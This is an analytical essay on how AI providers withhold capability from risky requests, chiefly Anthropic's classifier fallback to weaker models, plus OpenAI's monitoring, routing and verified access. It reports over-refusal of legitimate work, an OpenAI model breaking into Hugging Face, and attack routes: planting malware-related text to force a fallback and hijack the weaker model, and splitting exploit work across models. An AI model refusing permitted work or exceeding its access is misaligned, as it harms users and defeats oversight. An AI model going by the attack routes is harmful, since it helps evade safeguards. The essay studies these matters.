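Model providers can already read requests, so they can treat risky ones differently without waiting for a regulator. Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold its strongest public models, the Claude Fable series, with safety classifiers that pass many requests about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic calls this form of withholding "fallback", and outsiders have measured some of its effects.

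Each Fable model has a counterpart called Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, so differences between their test scores show how much Fable's stricter safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

### What happens to a flagged request

Classifiers check every request to a Fable model. They read everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules.

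| Subject | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Development of frontier AI models | Distributed training systems, AI chip design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Asking for its private reasoning word for word | Anthropic blocks the request |

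Anthropic's apps notify the user that the model has changed and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request is still in the history and can trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

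Programs that call the model directly get no fallback by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they receive a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A developer can have Anthropic choose the fallback model or can name up to three. The response then identifies the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the system tries to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid paying for attempts that Fable's classifiers would predictably decline.

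A classifier can also interrupt the stronger model partway through an answer. If the program displays text as the model writes it, the user keeps the partial answer and the weaker model continues from there. If the program waits for the complete answer, Anthropic discards the partial text and the weaker model starts again.

False positives can lower the quality of the answer and also cost the user money. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it declines before any output, but it does charge for declined requests about biology or frontier AI development. It says that charging discourages large-scale testing of the safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. At Fable 5.2's price, a harmless biology request with 200,000 tokens of new input would cost $1.60 before Opus began its answer, which Anthropic bills separately. The user also waits for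 the declined attempt before seeing the first word from Opus.

### Why the safeguards started broad

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards broad enough to catch some harmless requests. Opus 4.8 answered almost all requests about biology and chemistry in place of Fable 5.

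Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this as a safety margin. The classifiers block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a margin of requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers is therefore more likely to get a harmless answer from that margin than a dangerous one. A wider margin makes the system harder to misuse but gives weaker answers to a larger number of legitimate users.

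A dispute over one such gap took Fable 5 off the market three days after launch. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

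In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So the new classifier removed little or no dangerous ability by sending such requests to Opus 4.8, unless Opus's own safeguards stopped them. A fallback reduces harm only where the stronger model can do something dangerous that the weaker one can't.

### The biology revision and later rates

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In tests across Anthropic's products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

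Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives live vaccines as an example of the difficulty, since making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Opus would almost certainly have answered the laboratory technician's question about droplets in June, but after August either Fable or Opus might have answered it.

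Anthropic could have delayed the launch until the narrower classifier was ready. It estimates that this would have kept the model from all users for weeks or months, including the many who never ask about biology.

Later versions triggered the safeguards less often. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, collects Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports those for Fable 5.2.

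| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5, relaunched | More false positives in coding (no number) |
| August 7 | Fable 5, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

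The November figure combines a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and a drop of about 40% in biology blocks. If nearly all blocks were in those two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity.

The June, September and November figures can't be multiplied together to conclude that fewer than 1% of sessions now involve a fallback, because they count different things in different products and the July relaunch raised the rate in between. Part of the September fall also came from a policy change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously restricted, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

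Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a rate per session also means less to someone running long agent tasks. Suppose each request independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a fallback. A chat of five requests would have a 0.5% chance of at least one, but an agent task of 200 requests would have an 18% chance. A conversation also tends to stay on Opus, the weaker model, after a fallback, so one early fallback can leave Opus handling most of the task, which a count of fallbacks doesn't show.

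### The safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of safeguard. When it detected requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building systems to train them, Fable still answered, but its answers were worse by design and users were not told.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description, in which Anthropic listed three methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity), and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

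Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 attributes the safeguard to a concern that the company's models could help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker protections, though Anthropic was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that ban against the people most willing to break it.

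Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research, so the frontier would still advance while power became more concentrated.

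Lambert objected partly to the secrecy, while Howard objected to who gets to use the model. Secrecy can also waste researchers' time. A researcher who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who is given a deliberately poor answer without being told may spend weeks acting on it. Secrecy also leaves every other user in the field unsure whether a bad answer is a mistake or a safeguard.

Anthropic told *Fortune* on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, its system card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still withholds its best model from other companies' frontier research.

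Anthropic described the trade-off between hidden and visible safeguards in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Hidden safeguards can be narrow, because people who don't know they have triggered one can't easily work around it. People who see a notice know to reword the request and try again, so a visible classifier has to cover a wider range of wordings to be as hard to evade, which means more false positives.

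This reasoning is plausible, since attackers do learn from feedback, but visibility may have done little harm. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with few false positives and had begun charging for refusals there. It didn't publish the false-positive rates, so outsiders can't compare them with those the hidden version would have produced.

### How outside benchmarks changed

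Because fallbacks are visible, outsiders can count how often Fable itself answered. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects results for Fable 5 from before the June suspension. The GPQA Diamond rate in the table is the lowest that would explain the difference between the two scores on that benchmark.

| Test | Tasks affected by the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | First place, counting answers from Opus 4.8 |
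| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 53%, the highest score at the time |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | About 35% | 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on tasks that fell back |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | At least 37% | 93.2% with Opus's answers, 55.6% if refusals count as failures |
| ProgramBench | 100% | No score for Fable itself |

These rates are much higher than 5% because benchmarks contain a larger share of science and technical programming than ordinary use does. In ProgramBench, an extreme case, a model must reconstruct a program from its compiled form, which is also how people look for weaknesses in software whose source code they don't have. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's analysis, notes that Anthropic left Fable 5's ProgramBench score out of its system card for this reason.

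Some testers count Fable's refusals as failures, which measures what a developer gets without configuring a fallback. Others include Opus's answers, which measures what an app user gets. On GPQA Diamond, Fable ranked second with Opus's answers included and 94th with refusals counted as failures. On the Vals Index, compiled by the testing company Vals AI, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points, so the safeguards hardly affected the work in that index.

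The results from Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the exam when it worked alone, so the pass rate on tasks that fell back to it was only slightly higher than its usual rate. But those tasks may have been harder, in which case Fable would have scored lower on them too.

The twins, Mythos and Fable, give a cleaner comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo found no cybersecurity among the task subjects, which include physics simulations and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.1-point gap could be chance, but Anthropic attributes it to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. By November, the gap had nearly closed on a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos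 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

### Harmless work that the safeguards interrupted

Some of the interrupted work was plainly useful. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, who models disease spread at a research institute within the Gates Foundation. He said Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had switched away from Fable. The article calls the switch silent, although Anthropic had promised to inform users. Testers had a similar problem because Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log entry instead of in the answer.

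The July relaunch particularly affected programmers. According to the blog Rentier Digital, the testing project BridgeMind reran its coding benchmark the day after Fable came back. Nine of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8, and the testers scored each of those as zero. Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, although the model hadn't become worse at debugging. A user would still have received Opus's answer, but someone paying for Fable would rarely have got Fable's answer for this kind of work. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often programmers in general are rerouted.

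The problem is worse for security staff, who often need an answer during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model in July. Hugging Face's main cloud model, which Bianco doesn't name, refused to help with the forensic work, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, recommends that security teams track refusals and keep an alternative model ready. Automatic fallback to a weaker model, instead of an outright refusal, might have saved Hugging Face some of that time if the weaker model hadn't also refused and could do the work.

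Mowshowitz defends the system by arguing that Anthropic would never have offered the public Mythos without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using Opus for 5% of sessions was to use it for all of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable with broad safeguards instead of holding it back. It is a weaker argument that the safeguards had to be so broad, since Anthropic later removed most of the biology fallbacks and said the classifier still caught harmful and dual-use research.

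### When the weaker model is easier to attack

Falling back to an older model can create new risks, because that model may be easier to manipulate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for prompt injection with the production safeguards on, and paddo summarises the results. In one coding test, 64% of requests fell back, and all the successful attacks were on fallback models' responses, with none on the 2,826 responses that Fable wrote. In a test where the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on responses from fallback models.

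The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models because the classifiers send them the requests that look most like attacks, so Opus probably received harder cases. But Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

An attacker might trigger a fallback on purpose. The classifiers read web pages and files as well as the user's message, so someone could plant text about malware in a page to make the agent switch to Opus 4.8, then try to hijack the weaker model. For an agent that reads untrusted text, stopping the task may be safer than continuing with a less robust model.

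People can also obtain exploits by using a weaker model alongside Fable. The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours. The model never produced a working exploit on its own, but the company obtained four by adding a weaker model. Each request can look harmless even when the combined result is harmful, as in the earlier experiment where a weaker model broke biology questions into innocent-looking pieces.

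### Whether this is compute allocation

Fallback withholds capability by switching to a weaker model, but it doesn't ration computation. Anthropic doesn't set a smaller token budget for flagged requests, and developers can choose the fallback model's reasoning settings separately. A developer could let Opus reason for longer to compensate for the switch, but this would probably recover only some of the lost ability. In the cyberattack tests described earlier, the largest budgets tried didn't close the gap between weaker and stronger models on the hardest tasks.

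Switching to a weaker model tends to reduce spending. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench, a programming test, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would cut the cost by about half and leave an ordinary programmer hardly worse off. On exploit development, however, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. The switch provides protection because the older model lacks such skills, and the savings are a side effect.

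In some cases, fallback adds computation. If a classifier stops Fable halfway through an answer, Anthropic has already done half of that work and must then process the conversation again with Opus. The hidden safeguard for frontier AI research is the clearest example of reducing quality without reducing computation, since Fable itself would have written a lower-quality answer, probably with about the usual amount of computation.

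So Fable's record is good evidence about routing requests by their apparent risk, but weak evidence about the effects of a token cap. A provider could build a cap with the same classifiers and notices, and it would have the same false positives. The provider would also have to choose a limit that blocked attacks without stopping ordinary work.

Withholding capability this way also requires maintaining a gap between the two models. Pogorelec reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Falling back from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would therefore remove little of that ability. Anthropic still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests, presumably for this reason, and so has to keep an old model running. Rival and open-weight models also keep improving, which makes a refusal or a weak answer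 from Anthropic less of an obstacle to misuse.

### What the company's figures leave out

Anthropic's rates measure how often the safeguards intervened, but not how often intervening was justified. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the safeguards catch every harmful session. If 5% of sessions fall back, 499 of every 500 fallbacks are harmless. The rate could fall because the classifier improved, because biologists stopped asking, or because they moved to Mythos through a verification programme.

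The figures are even less informative about harmful requests that the classifiers missed. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In a separate evaluation, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Results like these show that the system is hard to get around, but they can't show how many people do so without being noticed.

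Estimating the harm prevented would require knowing what each flagged user intended, whether Opus's answer was good enough for that purpose, and whether the user then went elsewhere. Bianco argues that attackers can choose models with far fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If those models are capable enough for the attack, a fallback only inconveniences the attacker.

Data on actual attacks are also inconclusive. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls from June and September and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults who experienced a cyber incident. Effective safeguards would produce this result, but so would a model that made little difference to criminals in its first few months. A poll of individuals would also miss most attacks on companies and would be very unlikely to detect early signs of a rare catastrophe.

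Anthropic could fairly easily estimate how many legitimate users receive a weaker answer for each suspicious user who does. It keeps most Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, so its reviewers could read a random sample of fallbacks and publish the share that looked harmful in each category. This wouldn't show how much harm the fallbacks prevented.

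## Deployed systems that give more compute to risky requests, trusted users or paying customers

Anthropic's fallback withholds capability from risky requests. OpenAI has done more to publicise the opposite approach of using extra compute to check risky content. In September 2025 it also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. Both companies loosen safeguards for verified users, but the amount of compute a person can use depends mainly on what they pay.

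### OpenAI's second check on risky content

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what its Safety Reasoner reviews, and tunes them to miss very little. For images and for videos made with its Sora 2 model, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output in stages and can block it before it is finished.

The amount of checking also changes over a product's life. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and uses a lot of compute to apply them, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

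That figure is a peak, so the usual share was lower. It covers safety reasoning and presumably leaves out the small classifiers and any reasoning about safety by the model that writes the answer. OpenAI didn't name the launches or define "total compute", though it probably meant the compute for running the new product, not everything the company uses.

A 16% share means that checking used 19 units of compute for every 100 used on other work. If all the other compute went to producing answers and Safety Reasoner reviewed 5% of them, each review would have used nearly four times as much compute as an average answer. OpenAI hasn't published the share of answers it reviews, so the true ratio could be very different.

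OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. This is about 17% of the combined total, which is how the 2025 figure was measured. The similarity to the 2025 figure is probably a coincidence, because the newer system mostly checks OpenAI's own models during training and testing, and looks for behaviour such as data theft and unauthorised access.

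This system varies compute according to risk in two ways. First, OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covers all use with tools. Second, a classifier checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

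An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't charge customers for this monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the monitoring would add 2% to its total compute use.

Using more compute doesn't necessarily give better protection. Anthropic's newest published classifiers use far less compute than its first design and seem about as hard to beat. Extra compute also can't replace people in decisions that need human judgement. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages they are meant to read.

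### Sending distressed users to a reasoning model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon use more compute to answer some risky requests. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Under the new policy, the router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate in its tests (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

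Users noticed the switches later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a post reprinted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models for single messages, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", and The Decoder pointed out that this was much broader than acute distress. Some messages went to a version of GPT-5 designed for these conversations rather than to a reasoning model.

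Many of the people who complained were paying for a particular model, often the older GPT-4o. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One user complained of "secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater". A notice on each switched answer, like the one in Anthropic's apps, would have told users when routing happened, but it wouldn't have satisfied adults who thought they should choose the model.

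Within about a month of the announcement, OpenAI had replaced the extra inference compute with better training. On October 3, it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said the model now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router would send these conversations to Instant instead, so that people got a helpful answer sooner.

OpenAI later reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%. This fall mainly reflects the October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) attributes it to work on the default model, and the baseline was the August 15 version of that model. The 65% figure for self-harm also reflects other safeguards introduced over the same period, which may include routing. No published test compares the same conversations with and without routing.

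OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates how common these conversations are. The table's last column gives clinicians' ratings of responses to deliberately difficult conversations.

| Possible sign | Users in a week | Messages | Undesired responses, new GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% fewer |
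| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% fewer |
| Unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% fewer |

Together these categories make up at most 0.09% of messages. Giving those messages ten times the usual compute would add only about 0.8% to the total if the router flagged no others. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. If the router flagged 1% of messages, the same policy would add 9%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged messages would be in none of these categories.

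In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also ended the routing of distressed users, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. A source told reporters that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. Reasoning models were also expensive to run, and the router had raised their use from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

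OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the dispute about switching people away from it. Three months later, OpenAI described a different way to use compute on sensitive conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how many responses were still unsafe.

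Outside testers have since found serious failures. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The testers were checking alerts rather than routing, and ChatGPT may have missed the danger or detected it without sending an alert.

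### Verified access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic let verified users do security work that their safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). At that time, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). Both companies now have tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak, its security products, describe.

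| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
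| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol and some other models | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | None stated |

Anthropic is now more generous than OpenAI to individuals in one respect. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. A researcher with Daybreak Blue gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI only reduces refusals on that model for organisations with Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval.

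The higher tiers favour established companies. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic explained in October that it also considers where an organisation operates and is more cautious if its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies.

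Applicants have to give up some privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the outside company Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, the policy also allows a template of the user's face to be stored in some cases.

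Anthropic also requires data retention so it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. OpenAI treats retention separately, but a customer that uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally has to set up another form of safety processing, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Individuals applying to OpenAI need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key makes it harder for an attacker to steal an account that OpenAI already trusts. OpenAI admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, and then made them apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overrule or explain a failed check. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told one rejected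 applicant that there were no retries or appeals, but OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases.

None of these tiers helps the laboratory technician. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every level of its cybersecurity programme, and Daybreak also covers only cybersecurity. A biologist has to apply to Anthropic separately to have the biology safeguards adjusted.

Verification also doesn't give users extra compute. A verified user's Mythos requests count towards the same limits as Fable requests, and Pro plan users have to buy credits to use Mythos. Verified users may still use more compute, because a long agent task can continue where the safeguards would have stopped it.

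### Payment and scarcity

ChatGPT's voice limits are an example of allocation by price. OpenAI gives Plus subscribers up to three hours with the better voice model, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A $100 monthly plan includes 15 hours, and a $200 plan has no limit. Go subscribers also get three hours, but with a smaller model.

Anthropic's limits work similarly. Subscribers to its Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos, and then have to buy credits or switch models. For developers who call Fable 5.2 directly, the short answer priced earlier at 2.4 cents would cost 4.8 cents in fast mode and 1.2 cents in a batch. A hospital and an advertising agency pay the same rates, so an urgent medical question gets faster service only if someone pays for it.

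When capacity is limited, OpenAI often switches people to a smaller model instead of cutting them off. Since March 2026, it has switched paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In November 2025, OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, began offering a similar switch to users who had used 90% of a five-hour allowance, with the smaller model allowing up to four times as much use. Both switches depend on how much someone has already used, so a dangerous user below the threshold keeps the stronger model.

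OpenAI also changes how long its models reason at a given setting, for everyone who uses that setting. In January 2026 it reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time at the two lower thinking settings, saying that users preferred faster answers. It accidentally reduced the time at a higher setting too, and restored it on February 4. OpenAI says that in October it doubled the allowance for Codex and its Work tool on the $100 and $500 plans, and cancelled a cut it had announced for the $200 plan. These allowance changes depended on the subscriber's plan, not the task.

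A few exceptions are based on social value. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised security tools to nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and open-source maintainers, though applying doesn't guarantee funding. OpenAI also ranked its own research by purpose in August 2026. It had paused many projects until they could move to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. This is the kind of priority scheme described at the start, but it applied to OpenAI's own researchers, whose aims the company already knew.

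Payment is a poor measure of social value, but it covers the cost of the compute, and the provider doesn't have to read each request and decide how much it matters. Allocating compute by social value would require that judgement for billions of requests, and users would have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of theirs. Subsidies for known groups, such as open-source maintainers, avoid most of this problem because the provider judges each group only once.

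### Is identity fair evidence of purpose?

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the blog techtipsy, argues angrily against verification. The blogger, an engineer, had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they worked on. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission to protect their own service, when criminals could use open-weight models without asking anyone. They confirmed and fixed the problem with the help of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

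Some of the complaint is overstated. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and some organisations can keep their exemption from data retention. But Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require verification, so the engineer was probably flagged by mistake.

Tarre reports that OpenAI answers this kind of objection by saying that cybersecurity tools can serve attack or defence and that access should depend on who is using them. The tests of rating single requests support the first claim, since a defender and an attacker can send identical words. OpenAI's results with safety notes also suggest that information from outside a request helps, although those notes record what a user said earlier, not who the user is.

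How much identity verification helps depends on who gets verified. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help testing an exploit, 1,000 of them are attackers, and 5% of the attackers get verified, either with false documents or because they really work at a security company.

| Legitimate users who get verified | Attackers among verified users | Attackers among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 1,585 | 1 in 22 |
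| 20% | 1 in 397 | 1 in 84 |

In both cases, verified users are much safer than the average of 1 in 100, which is a good reason to loosen their safeguards. In the second case, unverified users are hardly more dangerous than average, so being unverified is almost no evidence of bad intent. A provider can still argue that even 1 in 84 is too many for a very dangerous ability, but it should base that argument on the severity of the harm.

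The second case is probably closer to reality for small developers. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan and OpenAI's requires individuals to pay, so people who can't afford a subscription can't prove they are trustworthy. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Others may lack the right documents or, like techtipsy, refuse to share them. Requiring payment makes it more expensive to open many accounts, but a criminal can usually afford a subscription more easily than a student can.

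A provider could reduce this unfairness by accepting evidence about the work as well as the person. For example, techtipsy could have proved control of the service by placing a code on its website instead of showing a passport. This wouldn't work for widely used software, because an attacker can install a copy on their own machine and test attacks there.
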